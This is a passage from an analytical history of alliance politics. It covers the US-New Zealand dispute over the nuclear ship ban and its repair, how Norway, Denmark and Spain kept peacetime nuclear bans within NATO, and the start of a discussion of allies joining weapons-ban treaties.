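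According to all these accounts, the network survived and New Zealand lost some American material. How much it lost is harder to settle. Hager was describing the volume of reports, many of which were of little use to Wellington (one was a weekly list of Libyan students in Britain), so the total could have stayed high while some of the more useful ones stopped. Jamieson ran the organisation that lost the most, and "terminated" may fairly describe what he saw. Hanson had spent years building the GCSB and had some reason to emphasise how close it came to ruin.

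In a secret cable of January 2010, American diplomats told Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, that intelligence ties with New Zealand had been fully restored on 29 August 2009, and that she should not discuss this with the media. The New Zealand Herald and RNZ (2010) both reported the cable after WikiLeaks obtained it. The restoration implies that some of the intelligence flow had stopped, whereas Hager's account might suggest that it continued in full.

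New Zealand went on supplying intelligence throughout. The GCSB's Tangimoana station intercepted 165,174 messages from French, Soviet, Japanese, Vietnamese and other targets in 1985–86, according to the annual report that Filer cites. Hager uncovered a larger contribution in Melbourne, where GCSB staff worked shifts in an Australian defence building from 1981 to 1991, operating a British listening station in Hong Kong by satellite link. The station's main targets were China and the Soviet Union, and most of what it collected went to the NSA. One GCSB employee estimated that New Zealanders made up 90 per cent of the intercept officers in the early years and about half later on. Hager calculated that the operation accounted for more than a third of the bureau's interception work during the 1980s, measured by staff numbers.

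That helps explain why the head of the NSA defended a country that his own government was punishing. New Zealand's intelligence remained valuable to the NSA, which in April 2013 listed what the country provided and put "collection on China" first, as The Intercept (2015) reported from documents that Edward Snowden leaked.

Secrecy made it easier for both governments to keep the arrangement. Hager argued that only secrecy had allowed it to continue, since the public wanted more distance from the alliance. Lange, who had been minister in charge of the intelligence services, wrote in a foreword to Hager's book that he had not known how far New Zealand was committed to an international electronic network. He called it an outrage that he and other ministers "were told so little". Washington could make a public example of New Zealand and still receive the Chinese and Soviet messages that New Zealanders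 were collecting.

Lange's government responded to the cuts by giving the GCSB more money and staff. In 1987 it decided to build a satellite interception station at Waihopai, in the South Island, which opened in 1989. Filer, following an earlier history of the Five Eyes, presents this as partly an effort to depend less on other countries' intelligence. Hager gives nearly the opposite explanation, that the NSA wanted new stations in the South Pacific because a new generation of satellites would send southern traffic down in narrower beams, which northern stations could not catch. Waihopai's computers then searched the traffic for the allies' keywords as well as New Zealand's. Both explanations may be true. Hager says that ministers who approved the station did not know about its links to the allied system, so they may have tied the country more closely to its partners while trying to make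 it more independent.

According to Neems, the GCSB acknowledged that its stations could not make up the loss if all American help with collection ended. New Zealand relied more on Australia instead. According to a 2007 American cable quoted by HuffPost, Helen Clark, the Labour prime minister from 1999 to 2008, realised after a coup in Fiji that the country had become too reliant on Australian intelligence. However, a 2010 commentary in Scoop, a New Zealand news site, described the country's access before 2009 as surprisingly generous for a state outside the alliance, and suggested that Washington's concerns about Islamist activity and China's growing reach in the south-west Pacific might explain it.

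### What never stopped

Some purely military cooperation also continued without interruption. Since the Second World War, the Five Eyes countries had belonged to a set of bodies that align the procedures and equipment of their armies, navies, air forces and communications. By Short's count, New Zealanders attended at least 75 of these bodies' meetings a year. Each body had a New Zealand representative in Washington, and some of these officers worked inside the Pentagon. The dispute never affected their positions. The New Zealand Defence Force (2026) now uses the label "Five Eyes" for military as well as intelligence cooperation among the five countries, though it says the name reflects no new agreement.

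Short thought that the Americans still accepted New Zealand as a coalition partner because of these contacts. The contacts preserved interoperability only in part. New Zealand's officers still helped to write common standards, such as those for communications, but its ships and aircraft had few chances to practise using them with American units.

New Zealand's trade with the United States was almost unaffected. The White House had ruled out economic sanctions in February 1985, and the United States took a larger share of New Zealand's exports and supplied a larger share of its imports in 1990 than in 1984, according to *United States and New Zealand* in Te Ara, the government's online encyclopedia. American investors also bought into Telecom and New Zealand Rail when Labour sold state assets. Fisher believed that the ban hurt New Zealand commercially elsewhere, because Margaret Thatcher's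 government in Britain disliked it and gave only muted support in New Zealand's trade disputes with the European Common Market.

### Who paid, and how much

The armed forces suffered most, although they had done nothing to cause the sanctions. Short found it ironic that the sanctions harmed the New Zealand institution most committed to working with the Americans and left it less able to do the jobs Washington claimed to value. Fisher noted that military officers had strongly opposed the ban, and suggested that this might explain a rise in resignations. Anti-nuclear voters and Labour members, who had wanted the ban, lost little that they would have noticed.

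Australia also faced extra expense and inconvenience because it had to run its exercises with New Zealand separately from its exercises with the United States. Fisher reported that Australia was paying some of the cost of extra training with New Zealand and wanted something in return. Australia was building eight frigates and pressed New Zealand to buy four more, which annoyed Labour's left wing. Peter Jennings, a defence analyst, had warned in 1988 that Australia might demand more of New Zealand than the United States had, and Short thought he was essentially right.

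Short and Alexander both believed that New Zealand's forces had deteriorated. Alexander attributed part of the decline in military capability to the weakening of ANZUS, through which New Zealand had received far more intelligence, technology and equipment than it provided. Short went further, saying that the forces could not be considered "operationally ready" after years of isolation. Both were serving officers who knew the subject first-hand, but they also wanted their government to repair the relationship, so their views call for some caution.

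A shortage of money makes their case harder to assess. Lange's government raised defence spending slightly in the 1980s, bought a new refuelling tanker for the navy and began upgrading the Skyhawks. But in March 1989 a government-commissioned report proposed a 12 per cent cut in defence spending, and Fisher feared that New Zealand could not replace its ageing ships and aircraft. A small force with old equipment might well have declined even with full American cooperation.

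New Zealand's operations in the Persian Gulf are evidence against the bleakest accounts of what it lost. It sent forces to the American-led coalition in the Gulf War of 1990–91. In February 1998 President Clinton called Prime Minister Jenny Shipley to ask for help with another coalition against Iraq, and she agreed. At the American headquarters in Florida, New Zealand was one of four countries with inner-member status, alongside Australia, Britain and Canada. During the 1990s a New Zealand frigate also served two three-month tours with the naval force policing the Gulf, and a detachment of patrol aircraft worked with the American Fifth Fleet. Short, who had been a liaison officer at the Florida headquarters, still worried that without exercises New Zealand could become a liability to the coalitions it joined. The deployments show that a frigate or a few aircraft could fit into an American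 operation, but they are much weaker evidence that a larger force could have done so.

Te Ara records that supporters of the ban thought New Zealand had also gained a distinct reputation abroad, room to build new relationships in Asia, and more freedom to choose which American operations to join. Critics replied that it had lost credibility in Asia and was free riding on security that others provided. Nobody attacked New Zealand, so the effect of its biggest loss, the American security commitment, was never tested. On the available evidence, the damage was serious for units that depended on large exercises, moderate for the armed forces as a whole, and slight for the rest of the country, partly through luck.

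### How the two countries repaired the relationship

Political ties recovered first. American officials began holding a few high-level meetings with New Zealanders in late 1990, after the National Party defeated Labour. In September 1991 Jim Bolger, the new prime minister, became the first New Zealand leader since 1983 to have a dedicated meeting with an American president. That month President George H. W. Bush also announced the removal of nuclear weapons from American surface ships, which left nuclear propulsion as the main practical obstacle.

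Bolger tried to remove the ban on nuclear-powered ships. He appointed a committee, whose 1992 report found the danger from such ships in New Zealand's ports so remote that it "cannot give rise to any rational apprehension". The public was not persuaded, and Parliament did not change the law. Short thought the attempt did some harm because it raised American hopes and then disappointed them.

Like the United States, Britain removed nuclear weapons from its surface ships, but it then resumed port calls in New Zealand. A British frigate and a tanker visited Wellington in September 1995, and a destroyer, HMS Gloucester, came in 1997. The US Navy stayed away because of its "one-fleet" policy. Under that policy, New Zealand's ban on nuclear-powered vessels effectively prevented visits by the US Navy's other ships too, as Stars and Stripes reported in *US eases three-decade ban on port visits by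 New Zealand warships*.

In 1993 Bolger proposed separating the defence dispute from the rest of the relationship, so that the two countries could improve other ties while still disagreeing about ships. Clinton's government came close to doing that. In February 1994 Warren Christopher, the secretary of state, restored senior contacts on political, strategic and broad security matters, but said the decision "does not signify a restoration of our previous alliance". Admiral Richard Macke, the American commander in the Pacific, said in New Zealand in 1995 that joint exercises could not go ahead until the nuclear issue was settled.

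The United States treated New Zealand inconsistently in the 1990s. In 1996 an American statute listed New Zealand as a "major non-NATO ally" for arms exports, alongside Australia, Egypt, Israel, Japan and South Korea. Short, who was then working at New Zealand's embassy in Washington, recalled that officials there were afraid to mention the new status publicly in case Congress decided the listing was a mistake. By the late 1990s the United States was holding military exercises with former Warsaw Pact countries but still refusing to hold them with New Zealand. It nevertheless offered to lease New Zealand 28 F-16 fighters on very favourable terms, a deal that Clark's government later cancelled.

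The freeze on military cooperation began to ease in the 2000s. In August 2005 the United States let New Zealand join an exercise off Singapore in intercepting ships that carry weapons of mass destruction. The American embassy would not say whether this meant a wider thaw, according to DefenceTalk's *US Signals Thaw In 20-Year Military Standoff With New Zealand* (2005). In October 2007 James Clad, a Pentagon official, sent Wellington a paper proposing a new defence relationship. Clark's government took months to reply, which made the embassy uneasy. By February 2008 the government was ready to welcome changes to the system of waivers governing military contact, but it asked that nobody announce them. One of its diplomats said that New Zealand would speak publicly only under "extreme duress", according to a cable quoted in the New Zealand Herald.

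The public part of the repair came under John Key, the National prime minister who succeeded Clark. The Wellington Declaration of November 2010 announced a strategic partnership, and the Washington Declaration of June 2012 set out principles for defence cooperation. A March 2013 report by the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, described the practical results. New Zealanders joined an amphibious exercise on the American east coast early in 2012, and American soldiers came to New Zealand to train in June. That summer New Zealand took part in the RIMPAC naval exercise for the first time in 28 years, sending two ships, a patrol aircraft and a rifle platoon. But its ships had to dock at a civilian pier in Honolulu, because they were still banned from American naval bases.

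Leon Panetta, the American defense secretary, dealt with that embarrassment when he visited Auckland in September 2012. He changed the policy so that a defense secretary could approve individual visits by New Zealand warships to American military and Coast Guard bases, though news reports described this as lifting the ban. He also eased restrictions on exercises and security talks, according to Voice of America's *US Lifts Ban on Visits by New Zealand Warships* (2012). The Los Angeles Times' *Panetta lifts ban on New Zealand naval ships* (2012) reported that American officials had informally explored whether New Zealand might revise its nuclear law. Jonathan Coleman, New Zealand's defence minister, said at the joint press conference that his country's policy would not change. About a year later, a Lowy Institute commentary described military ties as being at the level of an alliance "in all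 but name".

The last step was a visit to New Zealand in November 2016 by the destroyer USS Sampson, the first by an American warship in more than thirty years. The ship came for the New Zealand navy's 75th anniversary and was diverted to help after an earthquake struck the South Island town of Kaikōura.

In 1999 Short recommended that New Zealand first invite an American ship that was plainly non-nuclear, such as an oiler. He thought that access to bases, exercises and a defence agreement could follow. The two governments instead restored intelligence cooperation first, then signed declarations, then exercised together and opened the bases. They left the port visit, the subject of the original quarrel, until last.

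### What caused the thaw

Bush's 1991 decision removed the main reason for the punishment, but the ban on exercises lasted for more than a decade afterwards. Short blamed inertia. Improving relations would have required a senior American official to take time away from China, Russia or Japan, and New Zealand did not seem worth even a couple of days. Personalities may also have contributed. Short considered William Cohen, defense secretary from 1997 to 2001, perhaps the biggest obstacle. As a senator in 1985, Cohen had tried to strip New Zealand of a trade protection.

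New Zealand's military contributions sometimes helped. Those in the Gulf in the 1990s did not end the ban on exercises, but those in Afghanistan seem to have had more effect. New Zealand sent special forces there and ran a reconstruction team in Bamiyan province, and the Congressional Research Service considered these deployments instrumental in changing opinion in Washington. The timing fits, since the 2005 exception, the 2007 proposal and the return of full intelligence in 2009 all came while New Zealanders were serving in Afghanistan.

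Concern about China probably explains the speed and publicity of the thaw's last stages better than it explains why the thaw began. Many observers credited the thaw to China. The Nautilus Institute wrote in 2012 that Washington and Wellington had found common cause in China's rise, and The Strategist's *Leon Panetta rubs noses in Auckland* (2012) treated the visit as proof that the United States was serious about shifting its attention to Asia. But the Obama administration announced that shift only in 2011, after the United States had proposed a new defence relationship and restored intelligence sharing.

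A change of government in New Zealand had less to do with the recovery. Clark belonged to the party that had introduced the ban, and her ministers accepted the American proposal before Key took office. Key made clear during Panetta's visit that he would not reopen the law. Over thirty years New Zealand sent troops and intelligence but made no concessions on the ban, and the United States eventually stopped requiring repeal as a condition of cooperation.

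The Sampson's visit shows how little was left of the original dispute. Under the 1987 law, the prime minister must consider all the available information and decide whether he is satisfied that a warship carries no nuclear weapons. The visiting country does not have to declare anything. Key made that decision in 2016, much as Lange had proposed to do in December 1984. American officials had objected in 1985 to having their ships labelled in this way, but by 2016 the label revealed nothing, because Washington had long since announced that its surface ships would carry no nuclear weapons. The law still bars nuclear-powered vessels, which include all of the US Navy's aircraft carriers and submarines.

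The security guarantee is the one benefit that neither government tried hard to recover. Ayson noted that politicians across New Zealand's parties saw nothing to gain at home from restoring the alliance. When Coleman returned from signing the Washington Declaration in 2012, he assured New Zealanders that the new partnership was not "ANZUS in drag".

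## How did NATO members refuse nuclear weapons and stay inside the alliance?

Norway, Denmark and Spain all barred nuclear weapons from their soil in peacetime during the years when the United States was punishing New Zealand, and all three kept the American guarantee. Norway and Denmark had helped to found NATO in 1949, and Spain joined in 1982. Like New Zealand, they restricted what could enter their territory. Morrow describes alliances as trades, and bases are part of what a weak ally offers in exchange for protection. On that account, the three countries should have lost something by setting these limits. New Zealanders could read about the Nordic countries' rules in a newspaper article of October 1984, now on Papers Past, four months before Lange's government refused a visit by the USS Buchanan.

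### Norway assumed and did not ask

Norway, which borders Russia, set its first limit in 1949, as it joined NATO. The government declared that it would make no agreement obliging it to open bases to foreign forces unless Norway was attacked or threatened with attack. In 1957 it also refused intermediate-range missiles. Norwegian governments relied on the alliance to deter the Soviet Union and used these limits to show Soviet leaders that nobody was preparing to attack them from Norwegian territory.

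Norway never made its rule against nuclear weapons a treaty obligation. The Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Review of the consequences for Norway of ratifying the Treaty* (2018), written when parliament asked about joining the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons, describes the rule as a self-imposed political restriction for peacetime. This suited Norway's allies because a Norwegian government could drop the rule on its own in a crisis, so NATO could still plan to defend the country with all its weapons, including nuclear ones.

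Norway's ban on stationing nuclear weapons did not settle whether visiting warships could carry them. In 1975 Prime Minister Trygve Bratteli said Norway assumed that they did not. Norway could then approve a visit by an American ship without either side mentioning what was on board. The US Navy did not have to confirm or deny that the ship carried nuclear weapons, and the prime minister could tell parliament that the ban stood.

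Norwegian politicians have continued to reason this way. One told the Nordic Council that experience with the policy had been good and that there was no reason to think allies ignored it. But Norway does not ask allies whether they comply, so it would probably not know if they didn't.

Norway also invited its allies to train in the country, prepared to receive their reinforcements in a war, and, unlike New Zealand, admitted nuclear-powered ships. Its most valuable contribution may be its location. Defence Minister Tore Sandvik pointed out in a letter to parliament, Forsvarsdepartementet's *Svar på Representantforslag 267 S om å gjera Noreg tryggare* (2025), that Norway is next to Russia's strategic nuclear forces and submarines, which the United States must track for its own safety.

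### Denmark's exception in Greenland

Denmark adopted its peacetime ban on nuclear weapons in 1957. That November, its prime minister, H. C. Hansen, privately left the United States free to bring them into Greenland, which is part of the Danish kingdom.

American officials expected to need nuclear weapons at Thule, their air base in north-west Greenland. They believed a 1951 defence agreement already entitled them to store weapons there, but thought it important to find out whether the Danish government wanted to be told. On 13 November the American ambassador, Val Peterson, asked Hansen about this. Five days later Hansen gave him a written statement. Hansen called it informal, personal and highly secret, and limited it to one copy for each side, according to the U.S. State Department's *Informal Record of Remarks*.

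Peterson had asked only whether Hansen wished to be told, not for his permission. If Hansen had said yes, he would have had to object or share the responsibility, and a plain no would have looked like consent. He avoided both by declining to comment on how the Americans read the 1951 agreement, and they took this as a go-ahead. At the NATO summit in Paris that December, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles thanked Hansen for his "helpful arrangements" in Greenland, according to a record in the Nautilus Institute's *Denmark FOIA Documents*, a collection of declassified papers. Two months later the Americans brought four weapons and 15 non-nuclear components to Thule, according to *U.S. Letter to the Danish Government*.

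The arrangement was tested in January 1968, when an American bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed near Thule. In *Note from the Danish Ambassador (Ronne) to Secretary of State Rusk*, Ronne (1968) conceded a "lack of consistency" between Denmark's declared policy and the 1951 agreement. He also conveyed his government's thanks for American assurances that there were no nuclear weapons in Greenland or on flights over it. Four months of negotiation produced a new agreement, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. Denmark's parliament had asked for absolute guarantees for every part of the kingdom. But *The investigation*, a critique of an official Danish inquiry, notes that the agreement covered only Greenland, so American warships kept visiting Danish ports.

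### Footnotes and a snap election

Denmark also dissented in public between 1982 and 1988, when Poul Schlüter led a centre-right minority government that a majority in parliament could outvote on defence. The main dispute was over NATO's 1979 decision to place new American medium-range missiles in Western Europe while offering the Soviet Union talks about limiting them. NATO needs every member's agreement to issue a joint statement, so parliament made Danish ministers sign with reservations, often about passages the ministers themselves supported. NATO printed the reservations as footnotes, which let it publish the statements without Denmark endorsing every paragraph.

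The Norwegian foreign ministry claimed in a review that footnotes significantly weakened the influence of the countries that used them and undermined the alliance's unity. The ministry was arguing against joining the nuclear ban treaty and gave no example, so the claim is better read as an official recollection than as a measurement of lost influence. Denmark did keep its seat in the Nuclear Planning Group, where NATO ministers discuss nuclear strategy. When left-wing members of parliament wanted Denmark to leave the group, the Social Democrat Hans Hækkerup replied that the government should attend in order to state Danish views, and doubted that attending would make anyone question the Danish ban (Folketingstidende, the parliamentary record, 1988–89).

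By then Denmark had been through a sharper dispute. Retired American naval officers had been telling reporters that US warships routinely carried nuclear weapons into foreign ports. The Danish government replied that its allies knew about the ban and respected it, but did not explain how it could be sure. On 14 April 1988 the Social Democrats got a resolution through parliament. According to *The General Election in Denmark 1988* (Sauerberg, 1988), it noted that Denmark had refused nuclear arms on its territory, including its ports, for 30 years, and urged the government to tell visiting ships so. Sauerberg remarked on how innocent this might sound, but five days later Schlüter called an election, only eight months after the last one.

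*The 1988 National Election* (Kristensen 2004), which draws on American diplomatic cables, gives the fullest account of the pressure on Denmark. Schlüter told parliament that he feared for the agreements under which Britain and the United States would send troops to Denmark in a crisis. Early the next morning, George Shultz issued a statement of deep concern "at the request of the Danish government". Washington urged Britain and other NATO governments to speak up too, so that the dispute would not seem to be only between Denmark and the United States. The West German foreign minister wrote a letter about sharing risks and benefits, which his officials planned to give to the press.

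The Los Angeles Times' *NATO Uneasy Over Danish Bid to Bolster Ban on Visiting A-Armed Ships* reports that NATO's secretary general, Lord Carrington, said the Danish move would "run counter to the basis of NATO strategy". It also reports an American NATO official's argument that the rule, taken to its logical conclusion, would prevent allies from reinforcing Denmark in a crisis before war broke out. Every peacetime ban has this weakness, because the weeks just before a war are legally still peacetime.

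Some of this alarm was for show. The resolution did not require captains to declare anything, and anonymous NATO sources told a Danish newspaper that the alliance could live with it. Shultz objected only to carrying it out in a way that conflicted with the American policy of neither confirming nor denying the presence of nuclear weapons. Kristensen explains that the United States had avoided acknowledging the Danish ban because doing so would imply that a visiting ship carried no nuclear weapons. He argues that the resolution threatened American secrecy no more than the ban already did. His logic is hard to fault, but notifying a particular captain would have tied the implication to a particular ship, which was close to what Washington had refused to accept from New Zealand.

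The allies had also long complained about Danish defence spending, which was among the lowest in NATO. In 1985 the British defence secretary warned Danes not to expect British soldiers if they did not do more for themselves. In March 1988 a Danish general who held a senior NATO command resigned over underfunding. Defence spending was probably behind some of the allies' anger in April.

The election on 10 May returned Schlüter at the head of another minority government, but the majority that had forced the footnotes on him was gone. During the campaign, his aides had indicated that he would bring Denmark into line with Norway by stating the ban without questioning commanders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Participation in NATO Key Issue in Danish Election*. He did roughly that on 7 June, when the foreign minister sent every embassy in Copenhagen a note restating that Denmark did not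 accept nuclear weapons in peacetime, including in its ports. The note also expressed respect for the American policy of silence. Visiting ships would not be notified individually, Deseret News' *Denmark says NATO ships with N-weapons can dock* reported, and the new wording in port clearances did not contain the word "nuclear".

The United States declared the case closed in a reply that did not mention the ban. In July it sent the destroyer Conyngham, which could carry nuclear weapons, to the port of Aalborg. Kristensen describes the visit as a test. In September, Denmark let two more nuclear-capable warships visit Aarhus.

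The Danish government had never wanted the resolution, so it could soften it. In New Zealand, the governing party itself had made the promise, and Lange faced no election that he could lose to an opponent who would quietly weaken it.

### Spain traded a fighter wing for its membership

Spain had hosted American nuclear weapons before it limited them. In 1953 Francisco Franco's dictatorship let the United States use bases in return for equipment and aid, but received no security guarantee. Nuclear-armed bombers and submarines used these bases for years, as Portela (2014) recounts in *The rise and fall of Spain's ‘nuclear exceptionalism’*. In 1966 an American bomber carrying hydrogen bombs crashed near the village of Palomares and left radioactive contamination, which the Spanish authorities kept secret.

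In 1976, after Franco's death, Spain's new government negotiated a promise from the United States to store no nuclear weapons in Spain and to withdraw its missile submarines from the naval base at Rota. Parliament approved NATO membership in October 1981 by 186 votes to 146, and passed a resolution that banned nuclear weapons from Spanish soil unless parliament agreed otherwise. A conservative party had proposed the ban, which was a concession needed to get Spain into the alliance.

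The Socialists, led by Felipe González, had promised to take Spain back out of NATO. After taking office in 1982 they changed their minds, largely because they wanted Spain to join the European Economic Community, whose members expected it to stay in NATO. González still had to hold the referendum he had promised, so he attached conditions to the question. Spain would remain a member, but it would stay out of NATO's integrated military command, keep nuclear weapons off its territory, and gradually reduce the American military presence. Voters accepted this in March 1986 by a margin of about two million votes.

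The last condition led Spain to demand the removal of the 401st Tactical Fighter Wing, which flew 72 F-16s from Torrejón, outside Madrid. Portela notes that the jets had nuclear missions and that their bombs were in Italy and Turkey. González broke off talks in December 1987, and his government said that it would not renew the agreement for any American base unless the wing left. The United States gave way in January 1988. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) called this the first unilateral cut that a European ally had ordered in American forces since France closed bases in 1966. American officials complained that Spain would not carry its fair share, and the dispute eased when Italy agreed to take the jets.

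After settling the question of the fighters, the two governments reached a wider agreement in September 1988. The United States kept two air bases and Rota for eight years, compared with five under earlier agreements. For the first time since 1953, it would not pay Spain, because Madrid wanted to present the agreement as a pact between equals. A State Department spokesman said, "There will be no effect on our operations," according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Spain OK Defense Accord Covering Air Bases, Naval Facility*.

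The *Convenio entre el Reino de España y los Estados Unidos de América* (BOE, 1989) combines a ban on nuclear weapons with a promise not to ask about them. Article 11 makes installing, storing or introducing nuclear weapons in Spain subject to the Spanish government's agreement. An annex on port calls then commits both governments to approve visits "without requesting information on the type of weapons on board", so the United States may not ask about Spanish ships either. The United States gave up very little by accepting this, but Spain could describe the silence as mutual courtesy.

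Spain and the United States treated aircraft differently from ships. In an exchange of letters, Spain restated its policy that planes carrying nuclear arms should not fly over the country, and the American ambassador replied that his government fully respected it. Washington could give this assurance without committing itself on ships, which mattered most to its policy of silence about nuclear weapons.

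Portela shows that the ban also loosened over time. The foreign minister told parliament in June 1988 that the ban did not cover weapons in transit. The 1981 resolution had required parliament's approval for any exception, whereas the 1988 agreement required only the government's.

The fighters left by January 1992. Spain stayed outside the integrated command until 1999, when it joined under a conservative government, with ample support in parliament and no public controversy.

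### Why the outcome differed from New Zealand's

The United States did not punish its allies in proportion to the military harm they caused. Spain did the most harm by expelling 72 modern fighters, but it still got a longer base agreement. New Zealand lost its American security guarantee after turning away one old destroyer.

Geography explains much of this. Norway lies beside the Soviet submarine bases, Denmark controls the exits from the Baltic, and Rota supported American operations throughout the Mediterranean. The United States could not abandon any of these places without weakening its own position or that of West Germany. Snyder described this indirect dependence. New Zealand had no territory of comparable value, so Washington could punish it as a warning to other allies with little harm to its own position.

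NATO's need for consensus helped in a more limited way. Shultz suspended the ANZUS guarantee to New Zealand with a letter, but a NATO decision against Denmark or Spain would have needed every member's agreement, including that of the accused country. In 1988 a German official called the Danish question "a matter for all of the alliance", which brought more governments into the argument but also meant that Washington could not settle it alone. Consensus protects a member's seat and the formal guarantee, but it does little to protect benefits that the United States supplies country by country. Turkey, for example, lost the F-35 but kept its membership. The threats against Denmark likewise concerned reinforcements, which Britain and the United States would have had to send themselves.

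All three European governments also accepted the US Navy's refusal to say whether its ships carried nuclear weapons. Norway assumed that visiting ships complied with its policy, Spain promised not to ask, and Denmark, after its election, sent embassies a general reminder of its rules. Unlike New Zealand, none of them insisted on judging whether each ship was carrying nuclear weapons.

It is difficult to separate these causes because the countries that didn't ask whether visiting ships carried nuclear weapons were also the ones that Washington needed. The best available test is Denmark in 1988, where the allies' reaction changed within months although the country's location hadn't. They had tolerated the Danish ban for three decades, but protested when parliament wanted to notify each visiting ship of it. They stopped protesting when the government notified the embassies instead. The evidence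 is imperfect because the Danish government had invited some of the protests for its own electoral reasons. Still, it suggests that whether a quarrel arose depended on disclosure, and that geography limited how far Washington could take it.

The states' offers mattered less than they might seem. New Zealand offered to do more work in the Pacific, but this changed nothing. Spain's offer succeeded because the United States already used the other Spanish bases and stood to lose them.

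### The price of not asking

Evidence that these three countries lost access is hard to find. Kristensen describes warnings to Denmark but no case of an ally withdrawing a benefit. NATO moved a meeting of the Nuclear Planning Group from the Danish town of Kolding to Brussels in April 1988, but a British minister told parliament that the election was the reason (Hansard, 1988). Spain chose to stay out of the integrated command for 13 years after the referendum and kept its places on the Military Committee and the Defence Planning Committee. Denmark may have lost some influence because of its footnotes, but that loss can't be measured.

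Denmark's handling of its nuclear ban harmed voters more than the armed forces, because public assurances about the ban appear not to have matched practice. In 1984 a Danish defence minister said there was "no doubt whatsoever" that the ban covered even the briefest presence of nuclear weapons, including in territorial waters. Four years later, an anonymous Danish official at NATO said, "We know that in some cases allied warships carried nuclear arms into our ports," and that Denmark had "closed one eye".

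Hansen's letter stayed out of public view for far longer. After reports in the 1990s that nuclear-armed bombers had routinely crossed Greenland, an official Danish report blamed Hansen, who had died in 1960, for giving a tacit go-ahead. The foreign minister, Niels Helveg Petersen, evidently did not know what Hansen had allowed as prime minister in 1957. After meeting the American defense secretary, he assured reporters that nuclear weapons had flown over Greenland but had certainly never been on the ground. A few days later, in July 1995, he received the American letter confirming that they had been at Thule, according to *Denmark's Thulegate*.

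Secrecy also made the policy less stable. Kristensen traces the 1988 resolution to the government's habit of rejecting new evidence about warships without explanation. Members of parliament who could not get an answer tried to force the government to give one, which caused the confrontation that secrecy was meant to prevent.

The host countries also had no way to check whether the rules were followed. In 1968 Denmark had to rely on American assurances about Greenland, and Spain signed away its right to ask about ships. As far as the record shows, the bans kept nuclear weapons out of permanent storage in Norway and mainland Denmark, and out of Spain after the 1970s. In Danish ports the ban apparently failed, and in Norwegian and Spanish ports nobody could know whether it held. The doubt about surface ships ended only in 1991, when President Bush decided to remove their nuclear weapons. Kristensen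 thinks the political trouble caused by port visits, in Denmark and elsewhere, was one of the reasons for his decision.

Whether these were good bargains depends on what the governments wanted. They largely avoided hosting a nuclear arsenal and gave up almost nothing to their allies. But if they wanted to guarantee citizens that no nuclear weapon would enter the country, their own arrangements left them unable to keep that promise.

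### Since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine has brought all three countries closer to their nuclear allies, but all three bans remain. The American presence in Spain has grown again under the *Agreement on the Stationing of Two Additional United States Navy Ships* (govinfo), which the two governments signed in May 2023 within the framework of the 1988 treaty. It allows the US Navy to base two more ships at Rota.

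In 2022 Norway's parliament approved an agreement that helps the United States build military facilities in the country and reinforce it faster. Sandvik insists in his letter that the agreement leaves the rules on bases, nuclear weapons and port calls unchanged, because it does not oblige Norway to accept a permanent foreign presence in peacetime. His critics in parliament called the sites American bases and wanted Norway to cancel the agreement. Allied nuclear-powered vessels now visit 40 to 50 times a year, up from 10 to 15 a few years earlier, according to the Norwegian Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority's *Visits from nuclear-powered naval vessels*, last updated in January 2024. In 2026 Norway also agreed with France to discuss how French nuclear weapons could strengthen European security. Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre said that there would still be no nuclear weapons on Norwegian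 soil in peacetime, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway and France in nuclear weapons cooperation*.

Danish opinion has moved furthest. Denmark began cooperating with France on nuclear deterrence in March 2026. In June, Vibjerg (2026), in *Det er »meget opsigtsvækkende«*, reported that many Danes would now accept nuclear weapons on Danish soil even in peacetime, though their politicians had not agreed. On 3 December the two governments issued a joint statement on strengthening that cooperation (Statsministeriet, *Fælleserklæring om dansk-fransk samarbejde om nuklear afskrækkelse*). Denmark is not expected to host nuclear weapons, according to Erfurth (2026), in *Danmark underskriver atomaftale*.

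## How have allies joined weapons bans that the United States rejects?

Norway, Denmark and Spain set their own nuclear limits, so their governments could loosen them when a dispute with Washington became too damaging. A government that joins a weapons treaty cannot loosen its limits as easily. Since 1997, three treaties have banned whole classes of weapon that the United States keeps: anti-personnel landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. By the end of 2012, the United States was the only NATO member outside the landmine treaty. In mid-2025, 23 of NATO's 32 members belonged to the cluster munitions convention, according to *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025*, an annual survey by the Cluster Munition Coalition, which campaigned for the treaty. No NATO member has joined the nuclear ban.

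The cluster munitions convention combines all four kinds of restriction. A member gives up the weapon, must not help anyone else use it, and must urge other countries to join. Many members believe it also bars allies from storing the weapon on members' territory. Under Morrow's model, giving up the weapon should harm a member the least of the four.

### What counts as assistance

The landmine treaty, which 122 countries signed in Ottawa in December 1997, bans the production, use, storage and transfer of mines that the victim sets off (Abramson 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). The United States stayed out, mainly because it wanted to keep mines to defend South Korea. Members also promise never to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what the treaty forbids, but the negotiators did not define "assist".

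The promise not to "assist" in using mines creates a problem when members fight beside a country that still uses them. Suppose a Canadian tanker refuels an American aircraft that is about to scatter mines, or a British officer in a shared headquarters approves a plan that includes an American minefield. On a broad reading of "assist", Canada and Britain have both broken the treaty, and a member could hardly join an American-led operation at all. On a narrow reading, a member could do everything except lay the mines.

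Some allies that joined the Mine Ban Treaty defined for themselves what counts as the assistance it bans. When Canada ratified the treaty, it declared that merely taking part in operations with forces that used mines would not count as assistance. Australia went further, limiting "assist" to direct physical participation and declaring that its troops could protect an ally's personnel while they laid mines.

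Allies could make these declarations without anyone's agreement, but the declarations bound only the states that made them. Human Rights Watch, a campaign group that worked for both bans, argued in 2009 that ten years of practice under the landmine treaty supported a broad reading of "assist". Allies seldom had to find out which reading would hold, because the United States had laid almost no mines since the 1991 Gulf War.

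Negotiators of the Convention on Cluster Munitions tried to deal with the problem in the treaty itself. A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters small bombs over a wide area. Many fail to explode at first and can kill people years later. The United States did not attend the 2007 and 2008 negotiations, even as an observer, but it lobbied hard from outside. WikiLeaks published 428 American diplomatic cables about cluster munitions, sent from 100 places between 2003 and 2010. They show repeated attempts to influence the draft, particularly on joint operations and American stocks held abroad.

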